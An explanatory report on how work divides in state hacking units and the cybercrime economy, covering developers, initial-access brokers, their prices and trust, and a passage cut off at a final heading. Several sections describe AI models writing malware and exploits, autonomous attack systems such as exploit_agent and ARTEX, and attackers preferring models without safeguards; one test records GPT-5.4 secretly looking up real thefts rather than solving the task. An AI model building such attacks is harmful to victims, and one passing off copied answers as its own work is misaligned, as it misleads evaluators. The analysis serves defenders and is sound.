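# Division of labor in state hacking units and the cybercrime economy

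## The jobs in a sustained intrusion campaign

An intrusion campaign is a series of computer break-ins that attackers keep up over weeks or years for one purpose, such as reading a foreign ministry's mail, copying a company's designs or collecting a ransom. State hacking units, teams within or directed by a government's military or intelligence service, run some of these campaigns. Criminals run many others, and their trade in tools, passwords and services has become an economy of its own. Jakob Bund notes in *Hand and Glove* (2025), a paper from the Berlin research institute SWP, that analysts track more than 600 state-backed groups worldwide, yet operations linked to a state make up only 29 per cent of those in the European Repository of Cyber Incidents.

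A long campaign requires several kinds of work no matter who runs it, and different people usually do them. Whether one person or one AI agent (a language model that chooses and takes actions through software tools to pursue a goal) could do all the jobs depends on what they are and why people divide them.

### From the choice of a target to the money

Consider an invented campaign against a company that makes pumps for cargo ships. The attackers want a ransom.

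A campaign starts with target selection, when someone compares possible victims by what they earn, what a week's stoppage would cost them and which country's police would take the case. Jurisdiction matters a good deal because Russian security agencies tolerate criminals who leave Russian victims alone. By SWP's figures, only 3.6 per cent of the incidents that analysts believe originated in Russia hit targets there.

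The attackers also need developers to write exploits and malware. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability, a flaw in a program, to gain control the owner did not grant. Malware is software that works against the owner of the machine it runs on, and ransomware is malware that locks files until the victim pays. The developer whose ransomware will lock the pump maker's files may never hear the company's name.

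The next job is initial access, gaining the first foothold in the network. Some attackers use an exploit, and others use spearphishing, which means sending one person a tailored message to trick them into giving up a password. The pump maker's attackers instead buy a working login from an initial-access broker, a criminal who gains entry to networks and sells it. Buying access reduces the time and resources that an attack needs, according to *An Adaptive Multi-Layered Honeynet Architecture for Threat Behavior Analysis via Deep Learning* (2025).

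An operator then takes over. This is the person or agent who gives commands inside a victim's network after entry. The operator explores the pump maker's systems, finds the design files and the accounts, copies what looks valuable and then sets off the ransomware. The commands travel through infrastructure, meaning the servers, domains, accounts and relays that attackers use to run a campaign. Somebody has to rent these under false names and replace the ones that defenders shut down.

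Once the files are locked, the victim company writes to the attackers, and a negotiator answers. Another member of the gang has read the company's stolen financial records to judge how much it can pay. Victims also hire negotiators, and *Showing the Receipts* (2024), a study of the ransomware business, uses the word only for these third parties, who deal with the attackers after an infection. In larger firms, they probably work with a trading desk that can supply cryptocurrency in bulk. When the payment arrives, a launderer moves and exchanges it until investigators can no longer easily tie it to the crime and the gang can spend it. The gang's managers recruit and pay its members, set priorities and decide each person's share.

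The pump maker's attackers do not all work for the same boss. The operator is an affiliate, an independent attacker who uses a ransomware group's software and support and pays the group a share of the ransom. This arrangement is called ransomware-as-a-service. *Inside LockBit* (2025) describes how the core developers of LockBit, a well-known group, leased their ransomware to affiliates. The core staff of such groups typically draw salaries, according to *Money Over Morals* (2023); they build and advertise the malware, run the payment portal and maintain the site where the group publishes data from victims who refuse to pay. Both that study and *Showing the Receipts* call the core group the "ransomware operators", although the people working inside the victim's network are usually the affiliates.

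### Task, role, person, organization

A task is one piece of work, such as registering a domain. A role is a set of tasks that an organization assigns together. One person may hold several roles, and it may take many people to fill one.

It is hard to separate the roles when a hacker works alone. If one man picks the pump maker, writes the ransomware, breaks in, negotiates the ransom and launders it, the tasks still follow an order, but nobody has divided them into roles. Some real hackers partly fit this description. Nurse and Bada (2019), in *The Group Element of Cybercrime*, report that the head of the Carbanak gang, which robbed banks, could find software vulnerabilities and write the malware to exploit them himself. Even he worked with three others, who did not know one another and talked to him online. A hacker who buys a login and pays a launderer may have no colleagues, but other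 people still fill two of the roles.

Jobs also overlap in state units, even where labor is finely divided. In *United States of America v. Viktor Borisovich Netyksho* (2018), the Grand Jury for the District of Columbia charged twelve officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over the theft and release of Democratic Party documents during the 2016 election. According to the indictment, one department of the GRU's Unit 26165 did the phishing and the intrusions, while another developed and managed malware. In the malware department, one officer developed and customized the main tool, a second helped test it before use and a third monitored the copies running on victims' machines. A department in another unit, 74455, administered infrastructure. Yet one officer in the intrusion department, Ivan Yermakov, allegedly looked up victims on social media, scouted their networks, took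 part in stealing the emails and researched the security company that was trying to remove him from the network.

Other charges show a similar mixture. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* lists the alleged acts of six officers of Unit 74455. Three are accused only of writing malware components, one only of developing phishing messages and techniques, one of both, and one of phishing, reconnaissance and an attempted break-in. The department's *Four Chinese Nationals Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged* alleges that Wu Shurong, a hacker at the Chinese front company Hainan Xiandun, created malware, broke into foreign networks and supervised other hackers.

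A campaign can also extend beyond one organization. In one case, the U.S. Department of Justice charged five officers of the GRU's Unit 29155 and one civilian.

### What spies need and extortionists do not

Most of the jobs in the pump maker's case would also have existed if a foreign intelligence service had wanted the company's designs. The largest differences are in who chooses the target at the start and what happens to the data at the end.

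| Job | Extortion | Espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Target selection | Who can pay | What the government wants to know |
| Exploit and malware development | Affiliates often lease the software | Own developers, contractors or purchased tools |
| Initial access | Often bought from a broker | Own phishing and exploits, sometimes bought passwords |
| Operation inside the network | Reach the systems whose loss hurts, then lock them | Stay unnoticed and keep copying |
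| Infrastructure | Servers, payment portal, leak site | Servers, relays, sometimes front companies |
| Use of the data | Negotiators | Translators and analysts |
| Money | Launderers | A state budget, unless the state itself steals |
| Management | Recruiting, prices, shares | Tasking, reporting, review |

A spy service has to understand the material it steals, which is often in a language its hackers cannot read. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that officers of China's Ministry of State Security ran Hainan Xiandun, managing "computer hackers and linguists". SC Media described job advertisements from the company and other suspected fronts for translators of English, Cambodian, Indonesian and Vietnamese. *Chinese graduates lured to work digital espionage for APT40 hacker group*, published by Candid.Technology, reports that a Financial Times investigation later identified 140 potential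 translators, most of them new graduates of public universities. An extortionist does not need translators, because the victim already knows what the files are worth and the attacker needs only a rough idea.

DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) examined files leaked from a unit that it identifies as part of the intelligence organization of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It found teams for exploits, stolen passwords and phishing, and another that watched compromised mailboxes as mail came in, marked the valuable accounts and passed material on to human analysts. This monitoring has no natural end, whereas a negotiator's job is over when the victim pays or refuses.

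The two kinds of campaign overlap. North Korean operators stole an estimated $3 billion online between 2017 and 2023, according to SWP, so their state needs launderers as much as any gang does. Some campaigns also seek publicity. When GRU officers stole athletes' medical records, they and their associates wrote to about 186 reporters to promote the leak, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking*. They were doing a press officer's job, which spies seeking secrets and criminals seeking quiet payments don't need in quite the same way.

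### Why people split the work

Intrusion teams divide the work partly because the skills take a long time to learn. Writing exploits, moving undetected through someone else's network and reading contracts in Vietnamese have little in common, and few people master all of them. The evidence for this reason is mostly indirect. Yermakov had hacked for his unit since about 2010, yet while he and his colleagues were allegedly stealing email from the Democratic National Committee's mail server, he was researching the commands for managing such a server. Criminal networks recruit mainly through people they know, but Nurse and Bada cite research in which such networks turned to online forums when they wanted specialists. Ready-made tools weaken this reason for specializing, since people who buy finished malware don't need to learn to write it. But someone still has to write it, and that developer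 has even less reason to do other work.

A sustained campaign can take more hours than one person has, however gifted. The Grand Jury for the District of Columbia described GRU officers who recorded a single employee's keystrokes and screen over eight hours, and who later spent more than seven hours trying and failing to reconnect to malware that defenders had disabled. They targeted over 300 people. One mailbox yielded more than 50,000 emails, which at a minute each would take one person over 800 hours to read, or about twenty working weeks.

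Secrecy and legal risk also favor separating the jobs. Someone who knows only one part of a campaign can betray only that part. According to SWP, Russian services recruit outsiders on demand and divide tasks among them so that the discovery of one does not endanger the rest. An outsider's criminal record can also be useful. When officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, wanted a way into Yahoo in 2014, they approached Aleksey Belan, whom U.S. prosecutors had already indicted twice, and his notoriety helped to hide their own part. But separation protects people only if the parts share nothing. In the GRU case, one email account was used to register both the link-shortening account behind the phishing and a rented server, and one cryptocurrency account paid for both that server and the leak site's domain. Anyone who obtained those records could connect the phishing to the leak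 site.

Finally, some jobs need a particular place, identity or reputation. When phishing failed to get the passwords the GRU wanted, its teams travelled to Rio de Janeiro and Lausanne, broke into hotel Wi-Fi networks used by sports officials, and passed the access to colleagues in Russia. Dutch military intelligence caught such a team in The Hague in April 2018, with its equipment in the trunk of a rental car beside the target building. North Koreans who take remote jobs at foreign firms under false names depend on local helpers, often unwitting, to set up their laptops and file their employment records. SWP reports such arrangements in at least eight U.S. states and in Europe.

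A trusted name is valuable to cybercriminals, but it takes time to build and is hard to transfer. Nurse and Bada report that Darkode, a criminal forum with some 250 to 300 members, admitted newcomers only if a member sponsored them and they posted a résumé of past crimes and skills. Keeping a trusted name also carries risk, because it can tie criminals to old offenses, which gives them reason to change names often.

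These reasons do not apply equally to every worker. A machine that reads faster than a person would ease the limit on hours, but it could not sit in a parked car in The Hague. Every split also adds coordination cost, meaning the time and money spent fitting different workers' efforts together and the errors that result, so dividing the work further is not always worthwhile.

### The evidence and its biases

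Outsiders learn who does what in a hacking campaign mainly from leaked chats and files, indictments, forensic reports and market listings.

Leaks give the closest view of ordinary working life, although they record only what people wrote in one place. *Multi-Scale Temporal Structure of the Conti Ransomware Communication Network* (Cornell, Roughan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 168,740 messages from 450 user IDs in the ransomware group Conti, but one person may have used several IDs, and the archive has a gap of more than two months. The busiest members appear early in any stretch of the record, while less active ones keep turning up throughout, so a short extract undercounts the group's peripheral members. The LockBit database behind *Inside LockBit* covers little more than four months. For the Iranian files, DomainTools, a firm that sells threat intelligence, reconstructed the chart of teams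 from scanned Farsi documents. The chart resembles the departments that American prosecutors described in the GRU, which gives some support to both accounts because they concern different countries and rest on different material.

Indictments name individuals and dates, and are the most exact public source on who did what, but they are still accusations. Dark Reading, in *Mueller Probe Yields Hacking Indictments for 12 Russian Military Officers*, called the GRU indictment more of a political statement because the accused would probably never face an American court, so a defense lawyer may never test the details. Prosecutors also charge only people they have a case against. In the Hainan affair, they charged three intelligence officers and one hacker, but none of the linguists.

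Forensic reports describe traces on victims' machines, so they are useful for studying malware but contain little about payroll or translation. Most come from security companies, which choose their subjects with customers in mind. *A tale of two cybers* examined 629 commercial reports from 2009 to 2018 and found that only 82, or 13 per cent, discussed threats to civil society. Of 57 commercial reports on APT28, a group that others have linked to the GRU, 15 mentioned such targets, although civil society made up 21 per cent of the targets in one of the group's phishing campaigns. The study calls the result a "truncated sample". Commercial reports therefore probably overrepresent specialists with unusual tools and omit people who do simple work against poor victims.

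Market listings show which services criminals offer one another and at what price. But listings are advertisements, and dishonest sellers copy the signs buyers use to recognize honest ones. Listings also leave out the work groups do for themselves. According to Nurse and Bada, the best-organized and most technically advanced groups keep many services in-house, so counting only listings would miss much of their work.

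## Exploit and malware developers

Developers finish most of their work before anyone enters the victim's network, and their employer may be different from the intruders' and based in another country. The word "developer" covers several jobs.

A vulnerability researcher searches a program for flaws and describes those that an attacker could probably use. An exploit developer turns the description into code that reliably exploits the flaw. Both rely on reverse engineers, who work out how software behaves without its source code. A malware coder writes the software that will run on the victim's machine after the break-in. A crypter alters the finished malware so that antivirus scanners miss it (criminals also use the word for a program that does this). A tester then tries the malware on machines set up like the victim's and sends back whatever fails. The operator receives the tool with instructions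 and doesn't need to know how it works.

The pump maker's attackers used only part of this chain. They bought a login, so they didn't need an exploit, and they leased ransomware that others had already written, disguised and tested.

Someone who knows about a flaw may still be unable to exploit it. The investment firm a16z crypto studied thefts from financial programs on the Ethereum blockchain in which the thief briefly distorts a price and profits from the error. The firm's *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?* distinguishes between recognizing that someone could manipulate a price and assembling the steps that make money from it.

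Even a working exploit may need more development. In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by roughly 69 per cent of websites whose language a survey could identify, released fixes for two serious flaws. Many people expected mass break-ins. Days later there was plenty of scanning but no convincing public evidence of exploitation at scale, according to *php2shell*, an article by the security firm Hacktron. The article attributes this partly to the skill needed to adapt the exploit to each new target.

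### Why the work splits off early

A developer needs a copy of the software under attack but can work far from the victim. GRU teams had to travel to Rio de Janeiro and The Hague to get close to their targets, while the developers of their tools could stay at home.

The work is also slow. One common way to find the flaw a patch fixed is to compare the program before and after the patch, which is labor-intensive even for experts. An operator who has just got into a network can't easily stop for a week to do it. A group that wants tools ready when its operators need them has to start making them earlier, and it makes sense to give that job to someone else.

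Specializing in exploit and malware development makes sense mainly because attackers can reuse the code. LockBit's core developers maintained one family of ransomware for many affiliates, so each new attack required little extra development and affiliates didn't have to write their own.

State units can spread the cost in the same way, and the best evidence is tools used by several groups. DomainTools' *DPRK Malware Modularity* (2026) divides North Korean malware by mission. The spying tools, which the firm associates mainly with a group called Kimsuky, are built to avoid notice and may stay in a network for months or years. The Lazarus Group's tools steal cryptocurrency, and the group accepts a higher risk of discovery to work faster. A third group, Andariel, uses software that wipes or locks machines, often during political tension.

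According to DomainTools, the tools are built alike underneath, with recurring encryption routines, similar ways of packing a program to hide its contents, and similar loaders, which are small programs that fetch or unlock the main malware. The firm infers that the developers follow common guidelines or draw on shared internal code. If that is right, one group of developers supplies teams with quite different goals.

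The resemblance could also come from programmers taking their habits with them when they move between units, or from hackers copying public code and each other's. DomainTools worked from other organizations' reports, and its comparison with other countries cites Wikipedia in places. This evidence is weaker than the GRU indictment, in which prosecutors named the officers who allegedly wrote, tested and monitored one tool.

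Sharing tools also carries a risk for attackers. DomainTools argues that North Korea keeps its missions' malware separate so that when defenders expose one set of tools, the others keep working. Each shared component weakens that protection, because an analyst who knows one tool can use the component to recognize related ones. States seem to handle this risk differently. According to DomainTools, APT41, a Chinese group that both spies and steals for profit, reuses more of its tools across espionage and theft.

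### Campaigns that use only public tools

Some attackers write no code. They log in with stolen passwords and then run tools that anyone can download, so a campaign may not need developers.

Attackers who have a password don't need an exploit developer, and the malware they use can come from someone outside the campaign who may know nothing about it. An extreme example is ARTEX, a free kit that connects to AI models to plan and carry out break-ins. Its developer put it on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026 and said it was meant for authorized security testing. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* reports that the developer withdrew it on 8 October after attackers abused it, but copies, modified versions and a paid edition kept circulating. The FBI warned that people with "minimal technical expertise" could use the kit to mount elaborate attacks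 on several organizations at once. Intruders who used it against South Korean financial institutions stole the personal details of about 67,000 people. By the end of October, Google and its incident-response unit, Mandiant, had published a guide for defenders, *ARTEX and Friends* (2026).

The people who robbed the South Korean institutions may have had no developer among them, but they depended on a developer's work. The modified versions and the paid edition also suggest that once enough attackers rely on a public tool, someone finds it worthwhile to develop the tool further for them.

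Public tools suit some campaigns better than others because defenders can also study them. Google has already deployed detection rules for ARTEX, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. That may not matter to a thief, since the FBI found that some ARTEX intrusions went from choosing a target to administrator-level control in under three hours. A spy who wants to read a ministry's mail for two years has more reason to use malware that nobody has seen before.

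iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* reports that an Iranian group, which Google calls MUDDYCOAST, relied on public tools until 2025, when it used Google's Gemini model to write its own malware. This gave the group custom tools without hiring an experienced coder. But while asking Gemini for help with a script, its members revealed their encryption keys and the addresses of their control servers, which helped to disrupt the campaign.

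### AI in each of the jobs

In November 2025, Google reported the first malware it had seen that used a language model while running, in some cases to rewrite and disguise its own code. Google described the practice as "still nascent". In March 2026, Mandiant wrote that it did not consider 2025 the year in which AI directly caused breaches.

By May 2026, Google had seen attackers use AI for most of the developers' jobs. That month's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a regular report from Google's Threat Intelligence Group, describes malware that suspected Russian hackers used against Ukrainian organizations. A model had padded the malware with harmless code to hide its purpose, which is the job of a crypter. The padding in one program included 32 separate checks of whether the computer was on daylight saving time.

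APT45, a North Korean group, used an AI model to do a tester's work, sending it thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known vulnerabilities and check exploits for them. Google thinks managing such a collection of exploits would be impractical without AI. Other attackers experimented with replacing a researcher's experience. They gave a model a digest of more than 85,000 vulnerability cases, which a Chinese bug-reporting platform had collected between 2010 and 2016, so that it would read code more like an expert.

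Google mostly saw these uses separately, and described much of the work on disguising malware as experimental. It could not always tell whether the results reached a victim.

### The criminal zero-day of May 2026

The most striking case Google reported that month was a zero-day exploit, meaning one for a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Several prominent criminals had together planned a mass attack on users of a popular open-source tool for administering computers through a web page. Their script bypassed the tool's two-factor login, which asks for a code as well as a password. Google said it had "high confidence" that they had used an AI model both to find the flaw and to write the exploit, though it did not think the model was Gemini.

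The script was full of explanatory notes, laid out like a textbook example, and included a severity score that a model had apparently made up. This is good evidence that a model wrote the script, but little evidence of who found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a model for the code. To argue that a model also found the flaw, Google relies more on the type of flaw. The programmer had written in an exception that contradicted the tool's security rule. Language models are good at noticing such contradictions, while conventional scanners mostly look for crashes and unsafe handling of input. But careful human reviewers notice such contradictions too, so the evidence that a model found the flaw is weaker than the evidence that one wrote the script.

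The exploit also needed a valid username and password, which its users would still have had to steal or buy. Google alerted the tool's maker and thinks it may have prevented the attack, so nobody knows how well the exploit would have worked on real victims.

### exploit_agent

As of September 2026, Google had not seen attackers use "fully autonomous pipelines" on real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). On 16 November, Google announced in a new edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) that it had seen such attacks.

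Google's analysts found a staging server, where attackers keep tools and stolen files, that someone had left open to the internet. It held a system called exploit_agent, connected to several AI models, some among the most capable available and others running locally. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human in the loop* describes how the system compared the code of popular web applications before and after patch announcements to look for the flaw, then wrote an exploit and ran it. It did the work of a reverse engineer, a vulnerability researcher and an exploit developer, then carried out the break-in without human approval. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior Google analyst quoted in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, called it the first example her team had identified of an attacker automating all these stages to get into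 organizations.

The claim has important limits because exploit_agent worked on flaws that the makers had already patched, which remain open only where someone has not installed the fix. This is easier than finding a zero-day, which requires a model to search a whole program. A model working from a patch mainly has to read the old code, the new code and the maker's notes. Google's counts for 2026 fit that difference. Disclosures of flaws and the exploits for them nearly doubled between January and August, while zero-days rose from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 11, although August had 22. The counts do not show how many of the exploits involved AI.

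It is also unclear what exploit_agent achieved. The server held data stolen from victims, but NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google did not give the number of victims or show that the system's exploits had produced the data. The server also held scripts for guessing passwords, which the thieves may have used instead. A comment in Russian in a configuration file called the system a "pilot", which suggests a trial. Nobody approved the individual attacks, but somebody had built the system and connected it to the models. Google also sells protection against such attacks and promotes it in *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*, its short announcement of the report.

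The evidence of actual damage is better for a late August attack on PaperCut, a program that offices use to manage printers. The security firm GreyNoise, cited by NDTV, reported that an attacker used hundreds of AI agents to develop, test and deploy exploits, and broke into at least 395 organizations in 48 countries. The first break-in came just under four hours after the attacker started with an empty workspace. These flaws were also public, having been disclosed four days before the attack.

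AI also produces many exploits that don't work. After the PHP patches came out on 21 October, hundreds of useless ones appeared online, most of them probably written with AI's help, and security teams had to check them. Attackers who use a model also have to check its output, so drafts that are easy to produce may leave more work for testers.

### What tests of the models show

Controlled tests give a clearer idea of what AI models can do and how much help they need, but the public ones are small. In Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit*, a researcher asked Anthropic's model to attack the outdated copy of the Chrome browser inside the chat program Discord. After a week and $2,283 in fees, the model had a working exploit for flaws Google had already patched. The exploit would still have needed another flaw to reach a Discord user.

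The researcher spent about 20 hours on the work and taught the model nothing about exploits. Most of the help was noticing when the model was going in circles, ending hopeless sessions and nudging it in a better direction. This is closer to a manager's job than a developer's, although recognizing a hopeless session probably takes some experience.

In its later test, on the PHP flaws, Hacktron gave five models the same working exploit and asked them to adapt it to an isolated copy of a real website setup. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 3 hours 28 minutes and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 6 hours 10 minutes. The other three, open models that anyone can download and run, failed. The best of them, GLM 5.3, had not broken into the target after more than 20 hours. The difference is large, but a single task from a firm with a business interest in AI hacking can't establish a general ranking.

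Attackers often use the cheaper models. The FBI found that low-cost Chinese models were the most common in attackers' ARTEX setups, partly because they had no visible safeguards against such use. An open model may be good enough for an easy flaw but not for a hard one. The PaperCut attacker used a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, but a different DeepSeek model failed at the first step of Hacktron's PHP test.

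The experiment by a16z crypto shows how such scores can mislead. The firm asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to reproduce 20 past thefts without telling it how the thieves had carried them out. It wrote a profitable exploit in 10 cases, but the researchers then found that it had been looking up the real thefts in the blockchain's records and working from those. Copying a finished attack is much easier than inventing one. However, attackers can often do something similar by using a patch to locate the flaw it fixes.

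### What happens to the developer

Custom malware used to be worth a specialist's time partly because attackers could reuse it. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Google's finding that systems such as ARTEX have models write "single-use payloads on-demand", meaning malicious code to be used once. If code takes almost no effort to write, reuse matters less, and so does having a separate person to write it. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that AI lowers the cost of work that small criminal groups might once have needed a specialist to do. He thought well-resourced state hackers still had an edge in long, targeted operations.

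But people wrote ARTEX and exploit_agent, and attackers can reuse both even if they throw away the code the systems generate. Some developers may therefore switch from writing malware to building systems that generate it. State groups are already trying to build such systems. A Chinese espionage group used Gemini to design an automated attack system, though Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved while the group was still trying to build it. In November, Help Net Security reported that Google had evidence of a China-linked group building its own system, probably for espionage, even though free ones were available.

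## Initial-access brokers

The initial-access broker who sold the pump maker's login had first got into the network himself, made sure he could return and then looked for a customer. *The Role of Initial Access Brokers in Ransomware Operations* (2026), a brief from the threat intelligence firm ZeroFox, estimates that brokers do much of the work that usually takes attackers weeks. Brokers get paid without taking part in the extortion, which is riskier.

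Sellers of stolen passwords deal in bulk and often haven't tested them. Much of their stock comes from infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords and login cookies from infected machines. Infostealers infected 11.1 million machines in 2025 and yielded 3.3 billion passwords, cookies and other records, according to Help Net Security's *Agentic attack chains advance as infostealers flood criminal markets*. A broker may buy a batch of these records, discover that one gives access to the pump maker's network, and resell it for far more. Unlike a phishing contractor, whose client has already chosen the targets, a broker usually finds the network first and the buyer afterwards. Ransomware affiliates often buy from brokers and take over once they have the login.

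Some brokers buy network access from others instead of breaking in themselves. A business called RDPCorp advertised on a Russian-language forum that it would buy any network access at almost any hour, and it resold what it bought, according to KELA's *Analysis of leaked Conti's internal data* (2022).

### What a listing offers

Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) covers 530 sale threads that the security firm found on five criminal forums in the second half of 2025. Remote-desktop logins, which let someone control a Windows computer from elsewhere, were the most common goods and made up 21 per cent of offers. Logins to virtual private networks, the encrypted connections that employees use from home, made up 13 per cent.

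A login's rights matter as much as its type. An ordinary user's account on the company's Windows network, the most common level in Rapid7's sample, may give access to little more than one employee's files. A domain administrator controls the whole network and can deploy ransomware across it. About a third of the offers that specified a level of rights were for domain administrator accounts.

A listing typically gives the type of access and the victim's country, annual revenue and security software. The broker looks up the revenue online, so it may be wrong. ZeroFox finds that many listings also include the company's name, email domain or network addresses. These details help buyers judge the access, but they also help defenders who read the forums warn the company.

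### Prices

A victim's revenue affects the price most because it limits the ransom. Companies in North America, Western Europe and Australia cost more, and so do banks, hospitals and government bodies. Buyers also pay more for access that the victim is unlikely to notice. ZeroFox gives these typical prices:

| What the buyer gets | Price |
|---|---|
| Remote login with few rights | $100–2,000 |
| Ordinary account on the Windows network | $500–5,000 |
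| Administrator of a single machine | $1,000–10,000 |
| Administrator of the whole Windows network | About $8,167 on average |
| Access to a large enterprise or critical sector | $50,000 to over $100,000 |

ZeroFox does not say how many listings each range is based on, and individual sales can be much cheaper. The security firm VULONE reports in *Your Network Was Already On Sale* that access to a company with $3 billion in revenue sold for $10,000.

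Average prices can be misleading. The average asking price in Rapid7's 530 threads was $113,275, about forty times the $2,726 it had found a year earlier. But the earlier sample came from three forums, and Rapid7 had since added RAMP and DarkForums. According to DarkOwl's *What Is Your Data Worth?*, a few enormous listings, concentrated on DarkForums, distort the new figure. On RAMP, an invitation-only Russian forum that supplied 208 of the threads, the average was almost $6,400.

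Payments traced to brokers give another reason to doubt the large number. At the average asking price, the offers in all 530 threads would have totaled about $60 million in six months. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, found only about $14 million in payments to brokers in its latest annual count, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Chainalysis can't identify every broker's account, but the gap suggests that few buyers pay the highest asking prices.

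Prices have fallen at the cheap end of the market. ZeroFox puts the average price of low-level access at about $1,427 in early 2023 and under $500 by the first quarter of 2026. The Record, citing the firm Darkweb IQ, reports a fall from about $1,400 to $439 over the same years. The figures are so close that they may come from the same data.

### How buyers and sellers manage distrust

A buyer can't test a login without learning what it is, and a seller who reveals it before payment may never be paid. Even when both sides are honest, the buyer can lose access if the victim changes the password the next day.

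Escrow helps protect buyers from paying for logins that don't work. A third party, whom Russian-speaking criminals call a guarantor, holds the buyer's money until the buyer confirms that the login works. The guarantor is often a forum administrator or trusted member, but can't easily tell whether the seller has sold the same login to someone else.

Buyers rely on reputation, which favors a few established sellers. Two users posted 79 per cent of the threads that Rapid7 analyzed on RAMP. One of them, Big-Bro, was probably also the DarkForums seller BigBro. Rapid7 connected the accounts by their similar names.

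Some brokers take a share of the ransom instead of a fixed price. RDPCorp asked the ransomware group Conti for 35 per cent for a domain administrator's account and 15 per cent for an ordinary user's. A seller on these terms earns nothing if the login is useless, so the buyer takes less risk. However, the seller has to trust the buyer to report the ransom honestly. A member of Conti told his boss that people who steal passwords preferred a fixed payment.

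Criminals also take disputes to forums, though forums have limited power over the loser. According to a Nord Security researcher quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (2026), a leading affiliate of the Qilin ransomware group apparently took a complaint about an unpaid share to a forum and lost. He responded by founding a rival group, The Gentlemen, and luring away his former colleagues.

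The people who run a forum can endanger its members. The hacking group ShinyHunters accused the owner of DarkForums of fraud, though ZeroFox thinks the accusation was probably revenge for a scam. Police have also seized several forums, including XSS in July 2025 and RAMP in January 2026. The RAMP seizure turned records that had helped criminals trust one another into evidence, and ZeroFox judged in *The Underground Economist* (2026) that the FBI probably had personal details of the forum's users.

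Many brokers now sell privately. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Ransomware access brokers are moving their deals off public forums* that public listings fell from about 620 in the first quarter of 2025 to about 370 a year later, while ransomware gangs claimed more victims. Private sales are harder to monitor, but brokers without a reputation may struggle to find buyers privately.

### When an affiliate should buy

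Suppose an affiliate is deciding whether to buy the pump maker's login for $2,000. One in four such logins leads to an attack serious enough for a ransom demand, and one in four of those victims pays $400,000. The affiliate keeps 80 per cent of the ransom, so each login brings him an average of $20,000 before subtracting the login's price.

The chance that a login leads to an attack is invented, but the other numbers are realistic. Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026) gives a median payment of $400,000 for a recent quarter and cites a finding by Coveware, an incident-response firm, that fewer than one in four incidents ends in payment.

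Each attack takes the affiliate two weeks, and finding his own way into a network would take another two. In a working year of 48 weeks, he can make 24 attacks with bought logins and earn $432,000 after paying the broker. If he finds his own way in each time, he has time for only 12 attacks and earns $240,000.

The most he should pay depends on how he divides his time. Let *V* be the average return from an entry, *f* the time he needs to find one and *w* the time he needs to attack afterwards. Buying earns him more per week when the price is below

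*V* × *f* / (*f* + *w*).

If *V* is $20,000 and each job takes two weeks, the limit is $10,000. He might also pay more for better access. If a domain administrator's login cut the attack to one week, he could pay up to $11,000 for it and still do at least as well as with the $2,000 login. ZeroFox's average of $8,167 is below that.

An affiliate should find his own entry when ransoms are smaller. *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*, Chainalysis' report on 2025, puts the median payment at nearly $60,000. At that size, an entry is worth only $3,000 to him, and the most he should pay a broker falls to $1,500. He should also find his own if he wants one particular company and no broker has access to it. If he has nothing else to do with the extra two weeks, he loses little by searching.

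The broker accepts $2,000 for access worth ten times as much to the affiliate because other brokers compete with him and he may lack the skills or nerve for extortion. His business works only if he finds ways into networks faster than his customers could. A single scan or batch of stolen passwords can open many networks, whereas an affiliate working alone can attack only one or two at a time.

### Evidence against a fully specialized market

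*Entanglement* (Paquet-Clouston, García and colleagues, 2022) describes two studies that looked for "as-a-service" listings, one on eight anonymous markets over six years and the other on a well-known hacking forum over 11 years. Both found few listings, though the forums should be full of them if every job in cybercrime had its own market. There was still plenty of other evidence that cybercriminals specialize.

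The study of the eight markets suggested that criminals may find it hard to outsource the most important parts of their work. The problems with trust between brokers and buyers make this plausible. Another explanation, proposed by Paquet-Clouston and colleagues, is that many jobs need technical skill but no secrecy. A gang can hire someone to build a website or translate a text without saying what it is for, so it doesn't need to advertise on a criminal forum.

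To test this, they examined a public forum for internet marketers with over 400,000 members. Three of its users had run websites that spread malware for stealing bank details, and one of them had used the forum to order text for his sites. By matching usernames, the researchers estimated that at least 7.2 per cent of the forum's users also posted on cybercrime forums. However, different people can choose the same username, and most of these users posted little on the criminal forums. The results show that some criminals hire in the open, but they do not establish that this explains the missing listings.

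This explanation doesn't apply to brokers, since a login to someone else's network is hard to pass off as legitimate business. The existence of brokers shows that even the most critical work can sometimes be outsourced, perhaps because a login is unusually easy to hand over. It is a few lines of text, and the buyer can check it at once.

Even so, public sales can account for only some attacks. Ransomware gangs claimed about 718 victims a month in 2026, or roughly 2,150 a quarter. If each of the 370 listings in the first quarter had led to one attack, they would account for about one in six of those victims. For the rest, gangs must have bought access privately, found their own or used one entry to reach several victims. ZeroFox believes that brokers have moved much of their trade into private channels and that some ransomware groups now find their own access. Either change would reduce the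 number of listings, so the count alone can't show how much of the brokers' work ransomware groups have taken over.

### Between criminals and spies

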